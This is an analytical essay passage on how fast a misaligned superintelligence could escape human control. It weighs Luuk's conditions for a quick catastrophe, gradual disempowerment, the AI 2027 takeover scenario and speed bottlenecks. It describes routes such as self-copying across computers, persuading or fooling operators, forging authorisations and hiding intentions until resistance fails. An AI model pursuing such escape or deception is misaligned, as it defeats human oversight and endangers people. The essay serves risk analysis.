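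Luuk then sets out what a fast catastrophe would require, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs at the start or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly converts its knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe.
5. With that knowledge and control, it is competent to cause one.
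6. It quickly misuses that competence.

The second and third conditions combine into one requirement, that the AI has the knowledge or gets it quickly, so the chain has five requirements.

Luuk expects the chain to break most often at the third or fourth condition. If the AI needs a new physical technology, it has to wait for experiments that thinking harder will not speed up. If no single person or password can authorise a critical action, the AI may know what to do and still be unable to do it. Luuk lists persuasion as one way an AI might try to get round such barriers. But fooling one operator achieves little when a second person has to approve the action through a separate channel.

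The same analysis leaves two routes open. A dangerous machine may already exist behind a weak barrier, or everything the AI needs may be digital, so that it can experiment at computer speed. Luuk accepts that events could move quickly in the digital case, where automated financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems, for example, could happen before anyone responds. This exception is large because, to escape human control, an AI may need only to run copies of itself on more computers than people can find, which requires no new physical technology.

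Some advocates believe that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that, if this is true, safety measures based on limiting control are "ultimately futile" and only alignment remains. But Luuk denies that the claim follows from superintelligence. The AI would have to locate the flaw, obtain the means to exploit it and act before the defenders responded, and its chances at each step depend on how people built the particular system. This seems right, so the question is at least as much for security engineers as for philosophers.

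### Multiplying the conditions

Luuk attaches no probabilities to the conditions, but a list like this invites readers to multiply. If each of the five requirements has a 50% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

If each of the five steps has a 90% probability, their combined probability is 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59%. Someone who finds every step very likely should therefore be a good deal less sure of the conclusion, even though the story sounds convincing because each part of it does.

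But the answer depends heavily on how the requirements relate to one another, and they are probably correlated. If intelligence converts easily into practical power, the AI will find it easier both to acquire knowledge and to gain control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence does convert easily, and that each requirement has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30%, about ten times the first estimate.

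Some of the conditions should not count at full weight anyway. In Luuk's model, competence follows at once from sufficient knowledge and control, so giving it a separate 50% counts the same doubt twice. And anyone asking how quickly control would fail if a misaligned superintelligence existed has already granted the first condition and most of the sixth. Only knowledge and control are then left in serious doubt. The number of steps alone makes a great difference to the product:

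| Independent steps | Each step 50% likely | Each step 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Two (knowledge and control) | 25% | 81% |
| Five (Luuk's requirements) | 3% | 59% |
| Ten (the same story told in more detail) | 0.1% | 35% |

A sceptic can make almost any prediction look absurd by splitting it into enough steps and treating each as a separate gamble. Advocates can also make a takeover look too likely by listing dozens of supposedly independent routes to it.

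The product is also only a minimum for the chance of a fast catastrophe, because Luuk describes the chain as sufficient for one but not necessary, and other chains could lead there too. To turn 3% into a maximum, a sceptic would have to show that no other route exists. Luuk refers to work by Kaj Sotala, and by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, that maps AI catastrophes as many separate paths for this reason. The list of conditions is much more useful for finding out which one two people disagree about than for calculating a probability.

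### The objections sceptics actually raise

Written critiques make much of the difference between intelligence and control, but in conversation sceptics seldom bring it up. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and found no invented content. On existential risk the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. These are some of the optimists' reasons:

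| Reason for optimism | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 |
| AI has no evolved drive to dominate or survive | 6 |
| Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk | 4 |
| Control, not intelligence, determines the risk | 3 |
| Physical and infrastructure limits prevent a fast takeover | 2 |
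| Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 1 |

The two most common reasons concern whether a superintelligence is coming and whether people are the real danger. The reason about evolved drives concerns whether an AI would be misaligned in the first place. Only the last four rows, with ten chains between them, dispute the speed or success of a takeover. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and those who spoke in 2018 were judging far weaker systems, so the counts are only a rough guide to which arguments circulate. Still, they suggest that much public scepticism is not about how fast a misaligned superintelligence would escape control.

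Koçak and colleagues also classified the disagreements between optimists and pessimists. About 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned causes and effects, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts, and 11% concerned values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them and that block its messages much as a spam filter does. He adds that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure leaves no second chance to develop one. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, so another report on the latest model's abilities would probably not resolve their disagreement. They would need evidence about whether people could detect and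 reverse a serious failure.

### Unproven is not the same as false

If nobody has shown that a superintelligence could get the access it needs, the argument for a quick loss of control is incomplete, but that doesn't mean control would last. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. On that view, the right response to the argument is to gather more evidence.

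Some of the podcast guests go further and argue that any probability of an AI catastrophe is meaningless, because a valid estimate requires past cases and a known mechanism. That argument would also rule out a confident estimate that the risk is negligible. A sceptic who predicts that people would keep control also relies on claims that have not been established: that organisations will go on testing systems before trusting them, that the tests will catch an AI that is pretending, and that the barriers will hold against something better at finding flaws than the people who built them.

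Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments need an unusually strong justification to stop companies from releasing AI systems as a precaution, because such a restriction limits what people may do before anyone has clear evidence of harm. The justification should be stronger still if a less restrictive measure would work. They warn that precautions can also do harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which they consider a more serious danger if AI is a normal technology.

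Pessimists reply that an AI that waits until it can win will give no public demonstration beforehand, and that because a takeover would be irreversible, a government that insists on seeing one before it acts will act too late. This is a good reason not to demand conclusive proof, but advocates of restrictions still need to offer some evidence, because the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. They can at least show whether weaker systems acquire access that nobody gave them, and how well defenders respond.

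The burden of proof also depends on what each party is asking for. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption, an AI must perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gives it consequential decisions, so the burden falls on whoever wants to deploy it. This is compatible with asking a government to justify a ban. A power grid operator can refuse to connect an AI until its developer shows that it is safe, without first deciding whether the AI would ever try to seize the grid.

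## The case that control would be lost slowly, or without a fight

A power company that waits for proof before connecting an AI to its grid keeps control of the grid, but it may pay more to run it than a rival that connects one immediately. Several writers think that competitive pressure like this across a whole economy could end human control without any break-in or battle. This would make the premise about access much easier to believe, because people would grant the access themselves. But the process might take years, which would give people time to notice it and change course.

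### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It suggests that a more important reason may be that none of these systems can run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. As AI takes over the work, governments have less reason to do this, and strikes and votes lose much of their leverage. People could lose control this way even if no AI plans a takeover and each one does exactly what its owner asked.

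The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% has gone to pay for labour. People therefore do most of the producing and, as consumers, decide most of what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves few other tasks for them to move to. Employers also have reasons to switch to AI that have little to do with quality. They can copy it, run it all night and pay no social security contributions for it. And once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes automating it more necessary.

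Nobody has to become poorer for people's influence to shrink. Suppose that firms run mostly by AI grow 30% a year and firms that keep people in charge grow 10%. If the two groups start out equal, the share of business that people still direct after *t* years is

1.1<sup>*t*</sup> ÷ (1.1<sup>*t*</sup> + 1.3<sup>*t*</sup>)

Suppose AI-run firms grow faster than firms that people direct. Over ten years, the human-directed share of the economy could fall from 50% to about 16%, even as human-directed firms grow to 2.6 times their original size. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

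Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs need someone to hold them and pass them on. One that ruins its community therefore tends to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1, another company's model, will take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and owed much of its fame to human curiosity, so it is a mild example of the danger the paper describes.

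States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Rulers have to allow for the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it formed. Citizens could still vote while politicians passed laws that AI systems had drafted and few people understood.

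The oil states are probably the paper's best evidence, because they show that a government can gradually become less responsive to its citizens without AI. Norway shows that this can be resisted, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because harm can pass between them as easily as help. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens, it gains power over what they hear.

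In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit describes how people answer this argument in conversation. They say that the state will redistribute the wealth, then that democratic institutions and cultural values will keep the state accountable, and then that some economic or political measure will protect the culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on another system that may also be becoming less dependent on people.

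The same connections could also keep economies, cultures and states serving people if they start out that way, since each might pull the others back when they drift. The paper explains how decline in one could spread to the others, but does not show that it would. Much depends on whether people lose their leverage everywhere at about the same time.

### Would people notice, and could they reverse it?

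*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A long decline in influence is therefore not yet an irreversible loss of control if people could still realistically reverse it. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to a related worry about letting AI systems hold property through companies by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

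Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. The people in these scenarios lose everything without resisting, but workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands about AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Countries with different laws and traditions are also unlikely to hand over power at the same pace.

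Jedlička goes further and suggests that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause an upheaval big enough to redirect or stop its development. This "social singularity" could come before any such system exists.

That is a good argument against a smooth decline, but a weaker one against a permanent loss of control. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked. British kings also noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II lost his throne to a successor who accepted limits on royal power, though governments still act in the monarch's name.

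A gradual loss of control should at least be easier to notice than an AI that hides its intentions, because much of the evidence is public. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. But the early signs may look like good news. In their simplified model, wages rise as automation begins and collapse only later, before AI has taken over every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives another reason people might miss the change. They will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less well, human influence could fade even while people still hold every job.

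Reversing the process is harder, because whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may end up weaker than countries whose citizens have less say. People may also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that replace junior staff with AI stop developing the experts who could later maintain and correct their systems.

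So the number of years matters less than whether people's chances of recovery hold up. If each year brings an independent 10% chance of a successful correction, the chance of at least one in 20 years is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, because people keep losing skills and leverage, the total over the same 20 years is only about 19%. A slow loss is much safer than a quick one in the first case but only slightly safer in this one.

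People might prevent a gradual loss of control by asking honest and capable AI advisers where events were leading, and then coordinating to stop it. Kulveit answers that large companies and governments will build the most capable systems, so the systems will serve those institutions rather than individual citizens. The superintelligence in this report is also assumed to be misaligned, so its advice could contribute to the loss of control.

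### When events outrun steering

Another argument does not require people to lose their jobs or their votes. They might keep both and still find that their decisions came too late to matter. AI Impacts sets this out in four steps:

1. Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. The faster things change, the less people can control what happens, because they need time to foresee problems, understand them and adjust.
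3. Events could move so fast that people played a negligible part in them.
4. A future that people have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by their standards.

In this argument, humans could lose control even if every AI obeyed its instructions. Suppose a thousand companies each ask their AI for a profitable new chemical, and each receives one that passes the usual tests. If the products reach the market in a month but regulators need five years to find out which combinations are poisonous, nobody is in control of the result.

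A misaligned AI would make matters worse, and rapid change would also help it go unnoticed. AI Impacts quotes Joe Carlsmith's 2021 warning that if very capable systems follow soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and governments will have little time to act on the evidence.

The entry also lists five counterarguments. The first concerns the first step of the argument: it is unclear whether AI will generally speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology do. Whether it will depends on how much of the work of invention AI can take over.

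It is also unclear how much the survival of civilisations depends on deliberate steering. If they have mostly survived without it, losing the ability to steer might do little harm. But *Gradual Disempowerment* offers one explanation of how societies could survive without steering, which is that their institutions depended on people. Someone who doubts that steering ever mattered much therefore has more reason to worry about losing the protection that this dependence gave.

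The third counterargument is probably the strongest. AI should speed up both the problems and people's ability to detect and respond to them. If everything became ten times faster, people would be no worse off. But some parts of the response may speed up less than others. Suppose a problem used to take 24 months to become irreversible, and people needed six months to detect it and six to agree on a remedy. AI then makes the problem develop six times faster and cuts detection to two weeks. If agreeing on a remedy still takes six months, people need six and a half months and have only four. They could keep up by agreeing on some remedies in advance or by letting AI make more of the decisions, though the second option would further reduce their own role.

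AI Impacts adds that anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should meet a high standard of proof. This seems right for extinction, but people could lose control of events and survive. The argument from speed also seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies, without clearly identifying the ones that deserve it. To answer this objection, defenders of the argument would need to say how fast change has to be before human choices stop making a difference, and the entry gives no figure.

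### A long wait before a sudden end

A slow loss of control could also end in a sudden attack. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with two alternative endings. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI when they published it, though their median estimates were later. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI behaves much as MIRI expects and makes itself useful until resistance would fail:

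| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Researchers find signs that it is working against them. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy. |
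| December 2027 | Agent-5 is advising senior officials. This is probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. |
| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the armed forces adopt it. By December, factories under AI direction are building a million robots a month. |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal and a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their own goals. |
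| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. |

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 judges in December 2027 that it could plausibly launch an open coup, but that people could probably still shut it down. It prefers ordinary lobbying and good advice. The authors deliberately gave Agent-5 no power to hypnotise anyone through a screen, and they think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

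In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the month when people lose control and the attack. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the delay in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By the end of 2027 the AI is nearly certain that people will not take back control, so it loses little by waiting. It uses the time to build power plants, chip factories and robots, until it is extremely confident that it can survive without human workers. Lifland added that he and his co-authors had no strong view on the exact length of the wait and had not thought about it much.

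It makes sense for the AI to be so sure of its control and so unsure of its supplies, though Lifland admitted that this might be "a bit of a weird combination." An AI could have the full trust of every minister and still depend on human workers such as electricians.

In the same interview, Lifland explained why Agent-4 does not escape. The leading companies own most of the specialised chips, so a runaway copy would soon fall behind the systems it had left, and people might unite against it if they found it. If it stays, it can come to direct the company and later much of the government. This reasoning is easier to accept if one company is far ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. Lifland thought rivals might also make escape less attractive, because their AIs could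 help look for runaway copies. An AI that could not pass its goals on to its successor would have a stronger reason to escape.

*AI 2027* is a story, and Lifland said that many of its details were individually unlikely. It also describes a faster loss of control than the date of the attack suggests. Researchers find the warning signs in September, and people have lost control by the end of December. The attack comes two and a half years later. The years in between are peaceful and prosperous, but nobody could have used them to change the outcome.

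The scenario is unusual because people notice the problem in time. The researchers gather evidence, the newspapers print it and the committee meets. The committee wrongly decides not to slow down, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese project is only two months behind. In the other ending, the company slows down, switches to a safer design and narrowly keeps control. The outcome therefore depends on a choice that people were still free to make, and a quicker alarm would not have settled it.

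### How much a slow loss depends on speed

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI improved slowly. Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on its citizens over decades, and AI revenue could do the same. Speed makes the process harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues write, for example, that regulators may fall behind the companies they regulate, financial markets may move too fast for people to take part, and harmful ideas may spread before anyone has learned to recognise them.

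AI's speed can also lead people to give up control without the AI having to outmanoeuvre them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as slow and inefficient, and will remove it. People then get less practice at making such decisions, become worse at them and find it harder to object.

The argument about steering, by contrast, depends entirely on speed. *AI 2027* depends on speed for a few months. In September 2027, Agent-4's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so they do about a year of thinking in each week OpenBrain's managers spend deciding what to do. After December, the pace depends mainly on how quickly factories can build robots.

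Even a gradual loss of control might not take very long. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. That is one person's guess, but ten years is only two or three terms for many governments.

A gradual loss of control can also make a quick one easier. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not happen first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. If a misaligned superintelligence appeared after ten years of delegation, AI systems would already be running the factories, drafting the laws and operating the weapons. The superintelligence would need to gain far less access, and people would have fewer ways to stop it.

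## How much thinking faster speeds up acting

Even for a superintelligence that already had all the access it wanted, some actions would take the same time however fast it thought. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people might act a thousand times faster, five times faster or hardly faster at all.

People use "speed" for three advantages. A system may reason faster than a person. A developer may run many copies at once and get more work done in a day, even if no single copy is fast. Or a system may choose better and reach its goal in fewer steps. Suppose a locksmith has a thousand keys, one of which opens a door, and each try takes ten seconds. Thinking faster saves almost no time, because trying the keys takes nearly all of it. Nine helpers save no time either, because only one key fits into the lock at a time. But a locksmith who can identify the right key by the shape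 of the keyhole opens the door in ten seconds instead of an hour or two.

### What the hardware comparison measures

Bostrom's best-known figures on speed, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces from *Superintelligence*, concern single components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz):

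2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

The claim that machines could think ten million times faster than people comes from comparing a processor cycle with the firing of a neuron, but neither is a thought. The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel. Bostrom points out that anything it does in under a second cannot take much more than a hundred sequential steps, so it must do an enormous amount of work in each step. A processor core does very little in each cycle. AI chips perform many operations at once, but a large language model needs many billions of operations for every word or so that it writes.

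The ratio matters more for work that can't be split up, such as a long calculation where each step depends on the previous result. Brains are very bad at this, which is why a pocket calculator beats a mathematician at long division. Bostrom adds that many of the most useful algorithms work this way.

MIRI's more cautious figure of 10,000 comes from the same comparison. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. Dividing ten million by a thousand gives 10,000. They consider this allowance very generous, and they say they are not predicting what it would take to simulate a neuron. They also leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised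 if it needed many more than a thousand sequential steps. Their argument gives good reason to think that physics permits minds much faster than ours. It doesn't establish how fast the first superintelligence would run, because that depends on its design and on how much hardware its owners devote to each copy.

### How fast current models work

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes about 45 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 2,000 words a minute, or 13 times the speed of ordinary speech. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 69 tokens a second at its fastest setting.

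The time a model takes to finish a task is a better measure of how fast it thinks than words per minute, because a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives 19.2 minutes for each task in the company's set of benchmarks. That is 25 times faster than an expert who would need eight hours for such a task, but slower than a person who could do it in ten minutes.

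Greater ability has not always meant greater speed. At the next effort setting down, Astra's score falls from 57 to 55, but it takes half the time, 9.4 minutes per task. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late November 2026, the highest-scoring entry took 41.5 minutes per task and the second-highest took 14.1. But newer models can also be faster. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra needs about 40 minutes for a task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, where GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 and succeeded less often.

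Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a mode that runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. A misaligned AI with plenty of hardware could presumably speed itself up in the same way. But a single current system is probably only tens of times faster than people on long tasks, nowhere near ten million times. Running many copies produces larger gains in the amount of work done.

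### Waiting on the world

Bostrom's critics raised the problem of bottlenecks early. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly, who thought that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Computer engineers have a formula for this, which they call Amdahl's law. Let *w* be the share of a plan's time that people would spend waiting on the world, for a delivery, an experiment or a reply, and let an AI do the rest of the work *k* times faster. The whole plan then goes faster by a factor of

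1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

If a plan would take people 100 days, 20 of them spent waiting, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the other 80 days' work in just under two hours. It would still have to wait 20 days, so the whole plan would go about five times faster. If only one of the 100 days were spent waiting, the speedup would be about 91 times. The table also shows the results for a system that thinks 50 times faster than people, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and for Bostrom's hardware ratio of ten million.

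| Share of the plan spent waiting | Thinking 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 909 | 9,990 |

However fast the AI thinks, the plan cannot go more than 1/*w* times faster. If 20% of the plan is waiting, an AI that thinks ten million times faster than people would finish it hardly any sooner than one that thinks 50 times faster. The long dispute about neurons and transistors therefore matters only for plans with hardly any waiting.

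Some of the delay in acting comes from physics. Moving a drone a hundred times faster would take ten thousand times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, and existing machines would break long before reaching that speed. An AI would also have to wait for people. It could give its next sentence the equivalent of hours of human thought while the person on the phone drew breath, but that person would still take ten minutes to explain why the payment needs a signature. Running more copies would help where faster thinking would not, because a thousand copies could hold a thousand such calls at once, although each call would still take ten minutes.

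### Could a better thinker wait less?

The formula treats the plan as fixed, but a superintelligence would choose its own plan and would have good reason to choose one with less waiting. Once thinking is fast enough, reducing the waiting saves far more time than speeding up the thinking further. If the AI redesigned the 100-day plan so that 2 days of waiting remained instead of 20, the plan would go about 48 times faster instead of 5. Keeping the original plan and thinking ten times faster still would save less than two hours.

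A superintelligence could spend less time waiting for experiments by simulating them, as MIRI expects it to do. Simulation works well when people already know the relevant laws and can measure the starting conditions, as they can for a space probe. It works less well for a living cell, because much of the necessary information is still unknown. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that reasoning produces knowledge only once somebody has confirmed the result, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. That is a fair account of science, but an AI might act on a prediction that is probably right, without the confirmation that scientists would require.

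Another way is to run tests in parallel. Luuk answers that this raises the number of results per week without making any one result come sooner, and that some tests depend on earlier ones. Suppose a plan needs four tests in a row, each of which takes a week and has ten possible outcomes that determine what to test next. Someone who runs them in order needs four tests and four weeks. Someone who prepares for every possible outcome can run them all in one week, but needs

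1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 tests

An AI with enough laboratories could save time by running all the experiments at once, though 1,111 experiments are harder to hide than four. This would not help if a later test used a material that an earlier one produced.

The AI might also choose a plan that needs no new experiments. Criminals commit fraud, bribery and blackmail with centuries-old methods, and many computer intrusions exploit flaws that are already public. Luuk accepts that existing knowledge may be enough for a catastrophe, in which case any delay would have to come from using that knowledge to take control.

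### How far ahead can a plan reach?

An AI that skips a test relies on its own prediction of the result, so the time it can save depends on how well it can predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) examines the objection that prediction has limits no intelligence can overcome. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and each extra day of useful forecast may need many times more measurements. Human societies may be similarly hard to predict. A system that thinks a million times faster could work through more possibilities, but it would start from the same measurements.

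Research on human experts supports part of this objection. People become good at predicting something when the same clues keep leading to the same results and they quickly find out whether they were right. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, while intelligence analysts, court judges and stock brokers perform badly. Intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never learn whether they were right. An AI planning to escape human control would be in a similar position, because it could not rehearse the whole plan in the real world. But it could practise some parts very often. For example, a system that talks to millions of people gets rapid feedback on what persuades them.

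Sotala does not think these limits protect people, because people may be far from reaching them. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting contest, the Good Judgement Project, the best participants predicted political events more accurately than professional analysts who could read classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 in the second. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's forecasts 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they were better at working out what would have to happen for a prediction to come true, which is also a large part of planning.

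If practice and method can triple how far ahead a person can usefully predict, a superintelligence could probably see further still. Sotala concludes only that nothing known rules out AI systems becoming major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The contest results are evidence only about fairly narrow questions, most of which had clear answers within a year. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala also cites, put poker and warfare among the activities where the best moves reliably improve the odds but the outcome stays uncertain. If a takeover is like these, an AI could plan it far better than any general and still face a real chance of failure. It would then have reason to test its plan or wait for better odds.

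### Luuk's simulations of better choices

Luuk tried to measure the value of choosing well by simulating an agent that tests a pool of hypotheses one at a time. Confirming some of them raises the agent's score, and the others are duds. The agent cannot test certain hypotheses until it has confirmed others, much as a chemist cannot purify a compound before making it. Every test takes the same time for every agent, and thinking takes no time. Intelligence is a single number, β, the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random.

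If a fraction *q* of the pool is productive, an agent picks a productive hypothesis with probability β + (1 − β)*q*. The speed-up of a clever agent over an ordinary one is the ratio of their chances:

(β<sub>high</sub> + (1 − β<sub>high</sub>)*q*) ÷ (β<sub>low</sub> + (1 − β<sub>low</sub>)*q*)

In Luuk's main comparison, the superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and the ordinary one has β = 0.1. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 if half the pool is productive and 8.3 if only 1% is. As *q* approaches zero, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

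Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at every level of intelligence and measured how long an agent took to find all the available gains. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. "Authorisations" are ten important steps at which the agent must wait much longer for permission.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
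| Most knowledge in hand, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, 75% duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge, 90% duds | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The ceiling of nine follows from the definition of β and the two values Luuk chose, so it is not a discovery about superintelligence. Because β is a probability and cannot exceed 1, no agent could be more than ten times faster than an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1. If Luuk had given the ordinary agent a β of 0.01, the limit would have been 100. Luuk also tried weaker agents, and the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times faster than one that chose almost entirely at random. The simulations don't show which of these agents most resembles a team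 of human scientists.

In the first two rows, adding duds raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 only because the ordinary agent wastes so much time. The superintelligent agent gets slightly slower. An agent can therefore have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress. Even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one. Nearly all of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. Real gaps can be much larger, since a two-year experiment takes about a million times as long as a one-minute test of a computer program.

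Authorisations cut the digital speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that they slow a superintelligence disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since the superintelligence takes almost five times as long as before and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But the absolute delay is what matters for human control, and it is 41 units for the superintelligence and 56 for the ordinary agent. If a unit is a minute, the operators gain about 40 minutes, and if it is a day, they gain about six weeks. Luuk also assumes that authorisations are always granted after the wait. A real official could refuse, which would make the barrier stronger, and a real AI might forge the approval, which would remove it.

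Luuk calls the fixed length of a test "the model's strongest structural commitment". A superintelligence might invent an instrument that made every later test faster, or design one experiment that settled many questions. Luuk answers that the AI would have to test the instrument first. That is true, but the simulation leaves out any time the instrument then saved. Advocates of a quick takeover have this sort of improvement in mind.

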